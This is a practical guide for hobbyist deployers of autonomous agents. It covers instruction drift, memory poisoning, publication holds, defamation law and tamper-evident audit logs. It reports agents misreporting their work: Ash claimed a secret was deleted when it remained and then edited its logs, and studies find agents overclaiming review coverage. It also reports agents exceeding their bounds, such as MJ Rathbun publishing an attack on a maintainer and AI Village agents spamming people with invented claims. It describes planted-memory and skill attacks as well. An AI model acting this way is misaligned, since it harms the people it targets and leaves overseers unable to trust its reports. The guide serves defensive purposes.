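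For a few fixed jobs, Leah can use a simpler setup. She grants permissions to one job at a time, sets them to expire with the job, and deletes all stored approvals whenever she renews a job. If a job runs a script, she makes the script read-only so it can't change after she approves it.

### How instructions and memories drift

An instruction file can become outdated without anyone editing it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to use a certain command for progress messages. Although phrased as an order, it only records how the code looked when someone wrote it. The code may later change, but the instruction keeps its authority because Claude Code introduces the file with a statement that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. Memories go stale in a similar way. Ding and colleagues point out that an old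 note can override fresh evidence because nothing marks the note as expired.

Agents can also change by editing their own files. *Model Medicine* (2026) discusses an agent called Hazel_OC, which rewrote its SOUL.md over 30 days and produced the question "Is that growth or drift?" A single edit is often not enough to tell. The paper proposes four conditions for drift: the file is easy to change, the agent makes the changes itself, they build up in one direction, and nobody monitors them. It calls the result a syndrome, which is a strong claim to base on one main example, but the list is useful because a deployer controls most of the conditions. MJ Rathbun's file may have changed this way, since its deployer could not say when the combative lines appeared.

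Restoring the old file may not undo the change. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive ones. Under the second description, the system stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories, and gave the model five difficult workplace decisions, such as whether to install a security patch on incomplete information.

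Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

or about two-thirds. This is a small experiment, and it is not very surprising that a model with notes about impatient users gave brisk answers. A follow-up with two other models also found that most of the change remained. Tallam concedes, however, that the 50 unrelated notes added to the context could have altered the answers by themselves. The practical lesson holds even so. If Leah finds a bad rule in SOUL.md, she should look for memories from the same period and restore both from the same date.

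### How a stranger's text becomes the deployer's word

A memory file mixes what the deployer told the agent with what the agent read elsewhere. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how falsehoods get into memory in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They built a copy of Moltbook and had OpenClaw agents read it during heartbeats. Some posts contained no instructions to the agent but did contain false claims, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security hole. The heartbeats ran in the same session as the owner's conversations, so what the agent had read carried over into those conversations.

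When the user later told the agent to review the session and save useful findings, it saved the false claim in 91% of runs, and the claim affected its answers in a new session in 76% of runs. When the user casually asked it to jot down anything interesting, it saved the claim 27% of the time. With no request to save, it saved nothing. In a more realistic feed, where one post in twenty was false, the agent saved the claim in at most 29% of runs, and the claim affected later answers in at most 18%.

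All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and on a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current installations. A later update removed from the session's record any heartbeats with nothing to report, but the researchers warn that the risk remains wherever background reading shares a session with the owner's conversations. The rate of misleading answers also varied with the persona set in SOUL.md. In the test without a new session, where false posts appeared to have the most support from other users, the agent with a sceptical persona gave misleading answers 17% of the time, compared with 61% for the agent with a bold persona.

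Summarising makes this worse because it can remove the evidence of where a claim came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow when it sets up monitors in future. The model condenses this into a note that begins "user workflow memory". When the agent retrieves the note weeks later, the instruction appears to come from its owner. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may find nothing, because the note describes what looks like an ordinary habit.

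Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested what such notes can do on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. In one case, they had the agent record a made-up habit of issuing refunds. In a later session, a request for "the usual refund pass" made it refund a batch of payments without confirmation, which it would not do before. Across twelve scenarios and four models, harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time with clean files, 74.4% with false memories, 64.3% with planted entries in the identity and instruction files, and 68.3% with tampered skills (the add-on instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task). The researchers could give the agent the planted text directly, which is easier than getting it in through a web page.

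### Comparing the remedies

Making the core instructions read-only is the simplest protection. Leah's account owns SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and the skills folder, and the agent can only read them. The folder that holds the instruction files has to be read-only too, because on Unix systems a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and replace it. Skills need the same protection because they can contain harmful commands. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues tested, a skill for looking up internet addresses contained a hidden command that deleted the agent's whole workspace, and the model never examined the script. Since the agent can't edit the protected files, Leah has to correct outdated rules herself.

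Requiring approval for changes is more flexible, but in testing it also blocked most legitimate updates. When Wang and colleagues instructed agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing memory or identity files, the share of planted entries that got in fell from 87% to 5%. The success rate for legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model, because the models could not tell the two kinds apart. The test apparently counted an update as blocked if the agent stopped to ask, so an owner who answers promptly would lose fewer legitimate updates. The protection was also only a written instruction, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly 17% of the planted entries still got through.

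Keeping a version history and comparing the files daily doesn't make the agent less adaptable. Each night a script copies the files to a place the agent can't reach and lists the lines that changed. The weakness is delay. With a heartbeat every half hour, a bad rule can affect 48 wake-ups before Leah reads the list.

Software can help sort the changes. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, tested three ways of judging whether an edit to a skill made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. On 68 edits, keyword rules were right 63.2% of the time, a method that numerically compares the meaning of the two versions was right 91.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. However, the researchers had written the edits to lean clearly one way or the other, and someone trying to hide a change would make it less obvious.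 A language model reviewing an edit also reads any text an attacker put there, which could influence its judgment. Leah's files are short enough for her to read the changes herself and use a model's opinion as a second check.

In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the software labels each note as coming from the owner, a tool or an outside page, and the model can't change the label. If a note combines several sources, each claim in it gets only the authority of the least trusted source for that claim. Before the agent acts, the software compares the label with the risk of the action. Outside material is enough to justify looking something up, but sending, buying, deleting or changing a password requires a confirmation that the software itself recorded, so a note that says "user confirmed" isn't sufficient.

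Without a defence, attacks through summarised memories succeeded in up to 100% of cases in some tests. With the labels and the check, actions the user had confirmed still ran, and no unauthorised high-risk action got through. That is largely because the rule forbids exactly those actions, and it depends on the software labelling every source and risk correctly. Adding labels after the model had written its summary didn't work, because the record of the source had already been lost. Under this system the agent keeps learning, but it needs its owner's confirmation before it acts on a stranger's information in a way that affects other people.

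Labels protect Leah's agent with the least restriction on what it can learn, but they are also the hardest remedy for a hobbyist to build. She can approximate them by running the job that reads email and web pages in a fresh session and saving its notes in a separate folder that her private conversations with the agent do not load. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also suggest isolating heartbeats, but did not test this.

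| File | Who can change it | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and skills | Leah only | Changing its tone, rules or skills |
| USER.md | Leah, from changes the agent proposes | Using a new contact or preference before she approves it |
| MEMORY.md | The agent, from its conversations with Leah; she reads the changes daily | Treating outside text as lasting knowledge |
| Notes from email and the web | The reading job, up to a size limit; they expire after 30 days | Using these notes in private conversations, or keeping them for longer |

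## Deciding what the agent may publish without review

The upload program for Leah's greenhouse blog does not check what a draft says, so she has to decide which texts the agent may publish without her reading them first. She can enforce that decision with a publication hold, which is a delay or approval step between the agent finishing a text and the public seeing it.

### Five ways to release a text

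In the strictest arrangement, the agent only writes drafts. Leah takes what she can use, checks it, rewrites it and publishes it herself. This takes the most time, but for claims about named people she would have to do most of that work anyway.

Approving each post is a lighter form of review, because the agent finishes the text and a person only accepts or rejects it. Anthropic does this for a newsletter written by Claude Opus 3, a model it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that when staff interviewed the model about its preferences before retirement, it expressed interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works", and they suggested a blog. Staff read each weekly essay before posting it manually, but they don't edit it and have set a high bar for vetoing one.

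When a person posts each essay by hand, an essay can't go out just because somebody forgot to object. One essay a week is also not much to read. But a reviewer who won't edit must either publish a wrong sentence or veto the whole essay, and a high bar for vetoes favours publishing. That is reasonable for philosophical essays meant to show what the model writes. Leah has no such purpose, so she can correct drafts freely and reject them for small reasons.

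A timed hold publishes the text after a set period unless somebody cancels it. The blog keeps going when Leah is busy, and she can stop any mistake she notices. But her silence counts as approval, so if she is ill for a week, the hold only delays posts that are then published unread.

Software can check each draft, release the harmless ones and queue the rest for a person. The check can be a simple search for names, or a second model that compares each claim with its source. This saves the most reading time for the protection it gives, but if the software misses a problem in a draft, the draft is published unread.

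With direct publication, the agent posts as soon as it finishes. Molina Soler's diary works this way, which is defensible for a log of one's own software projects because most mistakes embarrass only the deployer. MJ Rathbun's blog was also a build log until the agent wrote about the maintainer who had rejected its code. It is therefore safer to decide whether each post needs review based on its content than to set one rule for the whole blog.

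| Kind of text | Suitable rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build log about the deployer's own work | Direct publication or a short timed hold, with a check for names | Errors are usually cheap to correct |
| Commentary on products, politics or local affairs | Approval of each post; a timed hold only for mild subjects | Opinions may rest on invented facts |
| Claims about a named or identifiable person | Drafts only for accusations; approval for everything else | A correction may not reach everyone who read the claim |
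| Emails and comments to strangers | Approval of each message | The message itself may be unwelcome, however accurate |

### Emails and comments are publishing too

A deployer who reviews only an agent's blog posts leaves it other ways to reach the public. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that an agent able to email real people or post on their websites is no longer sandboxed. The best-documented example comes from AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage that gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals in public view.

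On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 was given the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what it did from the project's records. The agent looked for the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. It found the address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change Pike had made on GitHub, a step that displays the author's email. Six minutes later it had sent him a long thank-you note. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

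Pike was furious. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", and van Rossum and Dan Abramov complained. The note to Pike was polite and accused nobody, so a filter for insults or accusations would have let it through. The agent needed a limit on whom it could write to.

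The agents had sent worse emails that autumn. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits screening tool that the agents had built, but in later emails the agents claimed that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

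Tekofsky found that when the agents promoted a puzzle game, their emails mostly started out accurate but began to depart from the facts after about five to ten emails. Someone who approves the first few texts and then lets the agent continue alone may therefore review only the most accurate ones. The finding comes from one project and from models that companies have since replaced, but checking a random batch of later texts takes little effort.

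Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that the team had not really worked out what to do about it. The team added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that they probably should have added it sooner, when the agents were writing to charities.

Willison first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would be better than instructing the agents, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register another account. A deployer with narrower aims than AI Village's can solve this with the two barriers from the permission table: a mail relay that delivers only to people who wrote first or whom Leah has approved, and a network allowlist that blocks webmail sites. AI Village wanted to see how agents manage in the real world, so these limits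 would have conflicted with its purpose.

Comments need the same treatment. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Opus 4.5 replied twice to comments on its blog because it did not realise it had already answered them. Another of the project's agents falsely described itself as a newcomer in a post. These mistakes were minor, but Rathbun also used an ordinary comment to alert the other maintainers to its attack.

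Saving a file can publish it. Molina Soler's agent uploads each entry to GitHub before it sends a version to the blogging site. If the GitHub project is public, people can already read the entry there by the time a reviewer holds the blog version.

An impersonator can use these channels to harm somebody else. In the last of their eleven main cases, Shapira and colleagues describe an impersonator who got an agent to spread an accusation within a community of agents. The agents that received it could have repeated it. Holding texts for approval would stop this only if the impersonator could not also approve them. Leah should therefore approve texts in a queue that requires her own login, and the upload program should ignore any chat message sent in her name.

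### Defamation when nobody read the text

Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. To "publish" it, in the legal sense, means to communicate it to at least one person other than its target. A draft in Leah's private folder is unpublished, but an email accusing a club member of theft is published once it reaches even one other member. A message that only another agent processes probably does not count as published, but it does if the agent's owner later reads it.

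Whether Leah read the text beforehand is relevant to whether the law treats her as its publisher and whether she was at fault, but not to whether readers received it.

In English defamation law, a claimant has to show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, but not that the publisher meant harm or was careless. The publisher can defend the statement as true or as honest opinion, among other defences. The Defamation Act 1996 also protects people who only helped to spread a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to know that it was defamatory. It does not protect the author, the editor or a commercial publisher in this way.

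The Act counts as an editor anyone with responsibility for the content or for the decision to publish it. Whoever set the agent to publish automatically arguably made that decision in advance for every post, even though the model composed the words. They would also struggle to show reasonable care if they had no way to catch an accusation. No English court appears to have decided such a case about an agent's blog, so this is a reading of the statute and not settled law.

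American defamation law requires fault. A Delaware judge set out the standards in July 2026 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). In Tennessee, whose law Google wanted the court to apply, a publisher can be liable for "negligence in failing to ascertain the truth". Public figures anywhere in the country must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

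If a public figure sues over a post, not having read it may protect the deployer better than having read it carelessly. The Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and a deployer who never saw the post had no doubts about it. But the court has also treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice, so a jury might count a message like "You respond, dont ask me" against the deployer.

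A private person has an easier case, and the dispute would be about whether the deployer was negligent in leaving the post unread. The deployer could point out that a newspaper is not usually negligent when it reprints a respectable news agency's report without checking it. It could also cite a Georgia court's May 2025 decision in favour of OpenAI, after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The court found no negligence and gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. However, ChatGPT gave that answer in a private chat, not a public post, and the one person who received it did not believe it.

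The comparison with a news agency is weak. Newspapers rely on agencies because reporters and editors there check their stories, while everyone who sets up an agent has reason to know that models produce false claims. Finding drafts that mention people also takes little effort. A deployer is hardly negligent for failing to read a post about tomatoes before it is published, but probably is for failing to read one that accuses a neighbour of theft, at least if the deployer had no rule for separating the two. No American court seems to have ruled on this either.

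The current cases mostly concern companies whose products answered a question. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not alleged facts showing who received the statements or that the company acted with actual malice, but Judge Adams refused. To show publication, the complaint described two people who had approached Starbuck about such claims and cited a figure of 2,843,917 recipients, which came from Google's AI and which Google calls unreliable.

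The ruling lets the case continue and decides little else. At this stage the court had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and Google had accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first statement on his list. A deployer that has received a complaint like that has a much weaker excuse for not reading what its agent publishes.

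In another case, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI summary invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts, the company wants more than $100 million, and a federal court returned the case to the state courts in January 2026. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary called him a sex offender. Schneier's *AI and Liability*, which mentions MacIsaac's case, argues that a company should answer for AI-written summaries exactly as it would if it had hired human writers. The argument is persuasive on who should pay, but it does not settle fault in the American cases, because a court that could ask what a human writer knew has to look instead at what the agent's deployer knew.

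A deployer may also try to rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what others post. The agent's text would have to count as information from "another" content provider, which is hard to argue for someone who chose the agent's task, persona and outlet. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling in *Bouck* that let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and binds no other court.

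### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further, ruling on 28 May 2026 that text generated by Google's AI was Google's own statement. The claimants were a Munich publisher and its subsidiary. In January, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and changing company names.

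German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct violates someone's rights, from an indirect one who only contributes. Courts had treated search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only after somebody told them about an obvious violation. The court, LG München I (2026), put Google in the direct category for its AI summaries, for reasons that build on one another:

1. The summary presented the material in its own words and under its own headings, so it did more than help users find other people's pages.
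2. It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The article it listed first did not mention the publishers at all.
3. Google introduced the AI and controls its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the sources.
4. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim those sites had never made. If Google owed them only the limited duties of a search engine, they might have had no remedy.

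Google argued that users can follow the links and know that AI can be wrong. LG München I held that the chance to check a statement elsewhere does not normally free whoever made it from liability. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such an order does not require fault, so Google could not have defended itself by showing that nobody there had read the text. German law does generally require fault for damages.

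The judgment also matters for agents that write commentary. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court classed the main accusation, about dubious business practices, as an opinion. German law protects opinions strongly, but this one rested on a false connection to other companies. The court also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. Google had to prove that the factual claims damaging the publishers' reputation were true, and could not. A deployer in the same position would need the source of every such claim, so the agent should attach its sources to each draft.

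Most of the ruling's reasoning fits someone like Leah. She introduced the agent, it writes in its own words, and a person it defames has nobody else to sue over an invented claim. Unlike Google, she does not control the model's algorithms, so that part of the reasoning fits less well. She does control the agent's instructions and whether anything goes online. That is probably enough for the ruling to cover her, but a German court would have to extend it.

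German courts do not all agree on whether an AI's words count as its operator's own. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees them converging and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But on 1 June a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand that such summaries draw on other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the conflict is not direct. Its reasoning offers little help to a blogger, since people normally read a blog post as the blog's own statement.

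Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced an appeal, so a higher court may narrow the ruling. Until then, deployers with readers in Germany should assume that a court there can order them to withdraw a false claim they never saw.

### When the EU requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to disclose when AI has generated or altered text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and the later date that legislators agreed for high-risk systems does not postpone it.

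The Act does not define "matters of public interest". The rule surely doesn't cover a post about a broken thermostat, but it probably covers one about a council's plan to close allotments. Leah's hobby blog is exempt from this rule and from the Act's other deployer duties, but a garden centre's blog would not be.

A deployer can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A garden centre whose manager reads each post and answers for it would meet both conditions. A named editor who reads nothing would meet only the second.

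Timed holds fit the exception badly. If a post goes out because nobody cancelled it within twelve hours, a human could have reviewed it but didn't. A business could argue that its whole system amounts to "editorial control", but that would be a risky argument when a label takes only one line. It is simpler to label every post and leave the exception to publications with real editors.

Grünecker also mentions a new, non-binding EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. Following the disclosure rule does not protect anyone from a defamation claim, because a labelled accusation can still be false.

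### Three drafts a day

Suppose the greenhouse agent now writes three drafts a day, and Leah needs five minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take her 15 minutes a day, or an hour and three-quarters a week. She sets the upload program to hold any draft that names a person until she approves it, and to publish the others after 12 hours unless she cancels them.

If a third of the drafts name somebody, she has seven to approve each week, which takes 35 minutes. She can choose whether to spend the time she saves on reviewing the other fourteen.

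The program compares each draft with the membership list and runs software that recognises names. It will hold some drafts unnecessarily because some plants, such as sweet william and certain roses, have people's names, but these drafts take seconds to approve. Missed names are more serious. Seven drafts a week make 364 a year, and if the software misses one in twenty, about 18 drafts that name a person will enter the 12-hour queue by mistake. If Leah happens to read half the queue, about nine of those will be published unread.

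The rule works best on the posts most likely to hurt someone, such as a claim that a named member stole tools, or a made-up quotation from the club's chair. It has more trouble with these:

- **People without names.** "The treasurer" identifies one person to every member of the club. The law asks whether readers would understand whom the text means, so the program should also look for job titles, usernames and company names.
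- **Harm that involves no particular person.** A post could recommend a dangerous mixture of cleaning products and pass the check for names.
- **Errors that look plausible.** In five minutes, Leah can notice that a post is an accusation. She can't investigate whether it is true, so she should reject an accusation she cannot verify.
- **Changes after approval.** If the agent can edit the file once Leah has approved it, her approval covers a text she never saw. The program has to publish the exact copy she read.

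The length of the hold matters less than whether Leah is available to check the queue. If she sleeps eight hours a night, any 12-hour period includes at least four hours when she is awake. But if she goes away, the program keeps publishing, and up to nine posts could go out before the 72-hour lapse rule stops everything. A safer version releases a draft only if Leah has opened the queue since the draft arrived. She still doesn't have to read every post, but the blog pauses if she stops checking the queue.

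### How the rule would have treated the Shambaugh post

Shambaugh's name was in the title of the attack, so even a crude check would have held it for review. A reviewer could have read its 1,100 words in four to five minutes and rejected it without going through his past work on matplotlib, because it accused a volunteer of insecurity and hypocrisy for closing a code request.

A 12-hour delay without the check for names would probably only have postponed the attack. By their own account, Rathbun's deployer read nothing before publication and left the post online after hearing how people had received it.

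The check would also have to cover the GitHub comment, which addressed Shambaugh by username and linked to the post. It would work only if the agent had no other way to publish. Rathbun itself uploaded the attack to its website, so it could have bypassed any review queue its deployer had only asked it to use.

Even if approval had been required, a deployer who answered "you respond, dont ask me" might have approved the attack without reading it. Keeping reviewers attentive is a separate problem. But having to click to approve the attack would have made publishing it the deployer's own act, and they could not have said afterwards that they had only heard about it.

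### Labels, a contact address and corrections

Readers can use an AI label to judge how far to trust a text, but many labels leave out who is responsible. The email to Pike came from "Claude Opus 4.5" and carried a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Willison saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces a message whose sender also introduces itself as an AI, an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbid it to use its operator's identity, and the opening names the model but not the operator.

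Anthropic's newsletter does better because readers know whom to complain to. Reletter's *Claude's Corner* shows a post with a notice that the post is part of an Anthropic experiment, that Opus 3 does not speak for the company, and that the company does not necessarily endorse its views. The notice is unlikely to remove Anthropic's legal responsibility, though, since the company's staff read and post every essay.

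Leah's label could read, "An AI agent wrote this post. Leah runs the blog and did not read this one before it went out. Corrections: leah@…" A claimant could quote the second sentence as proof of carelessness, but omitting it would mislead readers about how much checking the post had received, and a court could probably find out anyway that she had not read it. Leah should read in advance any kind of post that she would not want to publish with that sentence.

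Complaints sent to the contact address have to reach a person. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyer sent Google a complaint by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The lawyer used the form, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. The publishers said that another search had produced a similar summary in the meantime. LG München I counted both the email and the form as notice. Leah should therefore read the corrections mailbox herself and give the agent no access to it, so that the agent cannot answer complaints on its own.

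She can promise in a short corrections policy to reply within two days, to hide a disputed claim about a person while she checks it, and to mark each correction with its date and what was wrong. Taking down a harmful post and repairing the damage takes more than such a policy. A correction also names the person, so it goes through approval like the original. Someone who read Rathbun's apology beside the original post would have noticed that the accusation was still online.

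## Keeping logs that can show what happened

Before Leah can correct a wrong post, she has to find out what her agent did. The easiest way is to ask it or read the diary in its memory files, but both give her the model's own account, and the agent can rewrite the diary later. An audit log is a record that other software makes of each action as it happens, stored where the agent cannot alter it.

The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun relied on the agent's blog to see what it was doing. The agent also posted a copy of its instruction file there. According to The Shamblog, this copy matched the deployer's version except that it lacked the last several lines. Outsiders had no independent record to check either copy against.

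### What agents report about their own work

Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which their agents' reports did not match what had happened. Ash claimed to have deleted a secret that was still on the mail provider's server. When a researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, to list every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned 18.

Ash had also published the names of six researchers without asking them. When one of them demanded that it delete everything, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the names were still in the conversation in its context, and a second researcher noticed the contradiction. Ash then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it, since it had no way to mute the channel.

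The same episode shows why an agent's diary is poor evidence. Agents are supposed to add entries to OpenClaw's daily logs without changing old ones, but Ash edited its logs because someone other than its owner complained. Earlier, its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day in a post. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash wrote about resetting its email under the line "Nuclear options work", although the reset had not deleted the secret. It posted and removed several versions.

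Larger studies suggest that such reports are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fitted into the models' context.

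Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In more than half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in most of the rest it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file, so a reader who trusted the report would also have missed real problems.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables, but its new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting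 the server and seeing the same errors.

Once a user challenged a claim like this, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. With an unattended agent, there may be nobody to restart the server. Both studies concern technical work, but a blogging agent can just as easily report that it checked a source it never opened.

### What to record

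Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight kinds of information about each action, from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. For an agent like Leah's, nine fields cover most of this:

| Field | Example entry | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 02:14:07 UTC, from the harness's clock | Puts events in order |
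| Trigger | Scheduled job "weekly post" | Separates scheduled work from work that a stranger's email started |
| Model and version | The exact version name that the provider returned | Reveals whether behaviour changed after a model update |
| Instruction-file version | Fingerprints of SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | Dates every change to the rules |
| Inputs read | Email 4471 and memory note 12, each with its source | Allows Leah to trace a false claim to its origin |
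| Tool call | The command or request exactly as the harness ran it | Establishes what the agent did |
| Credential used | "Blog mailbox, draft only" | Identifies the access to cancel |
| Result | The service's reply, any error, and what changed | Exposes false reports of success |
| Human approval | Who approved which exact text and when, or "none" | Establishes whether a person agreed to this action |

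The credential field should contain the credential's name and never the password, so that the log doesn't expose passwords. The harness should also record blocked actions, because a series of refused attempts may be the first sign of trouble. If Rathbun's deployer had recorded the instruction file's version, they could have said when "Don't stand down" appeared in the file.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. It varies between models, may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. Leah loses little by omitting it too, since a model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

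The inputs are the hardest field to fill in, because text changes as it moves through the harness. A summary may drop one of Leah's rules, or a memory note may lose the name of the website it came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore record every such move as well as every tool call. They cite tests in which summaries of a long session kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints.

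They tested their logger on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a rule missing from a summary or an old approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Type of log | Faults detected | False alarms on clean runs | Faults traced to the step where they began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry, a standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
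| Every move of text, with its source | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the last figure in the bottom row fell to 48.3%. They chose both the faults and the fields, and they haven't tested the logger on agents in production, so it will probably do worse on real incidents. But the comparison suggests that a log of tool calls, the easiest kind to set up, can miss most of what went wrong.

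Logging usually takes little storage or time. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte, and writing each one took a small fraction of a millisecond. But if an agent works by looking at screenshots, storing them can take gigabytes over a thousand steps.

### Where to keep it

The program that carries out an action should write the log entry, because the model may misreport what it did. For Leah, that means the upload program for posts, the mail relay for emails and the harness for everything else.

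OpenClaw stores its transcripts on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with command-line access may be able to edit them. Leah should send each entry immediately to a second machine or a storage account, using a credential that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Some storage services have a write-once setting, which prevents anyone from deleting a file before a chosen date.

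She also has to decide what happens if the log store is unreachable. The safest rule is that the agent may keep reading and drafting, but the upload program and mail relay should not send anything until they can record it. An outage at the storage company would then delay posts and emails for a few hours, which would not harm a greenhouse club.

### A three-entry example

People with access to the log, including Leah, can still change it after it is moved out of the agent's reach. A hash chain makes their changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula calculates from a text, and each entry in the chain contains the hash of the entry before it.

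Real systems use a formula such as SHA-256, but a toy formula is enough to show the mechanism. The toy formula adds up the letters of the entry, with A = 1 through Z = 26, then adds three times the previous hash and keeps only the last two digits of the total.

| Entry | Text | Stored hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | READ INBOX | 00 | 0 + 92 = 92 |
| 2 | SEND REPLY | 92 | 276 + 118 = 394, so 94 |
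| 3 | SAVE NOTE | 94 | 282 + 101 = 383, so 83 |

Every night, a script sends the latest hash, here 83, to the club's secretary.

Suppose the reply in entry 2 insulted somebody, and someone changes the entry to SAVE REPLY so that the agent appears only to have saved a draft. The letters now add up to 123 instead of 118, so the hash of entry 2 becomes 99. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 94, and a checking program reports the mismatch. The forger can change that 94 to 99, but then the hash of entry 3 becomes 98, which doesn't match the 83 that the secretary has.

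The toy formula is easy to cheat because rearranging an entry's letters doesn't change its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash as the first.

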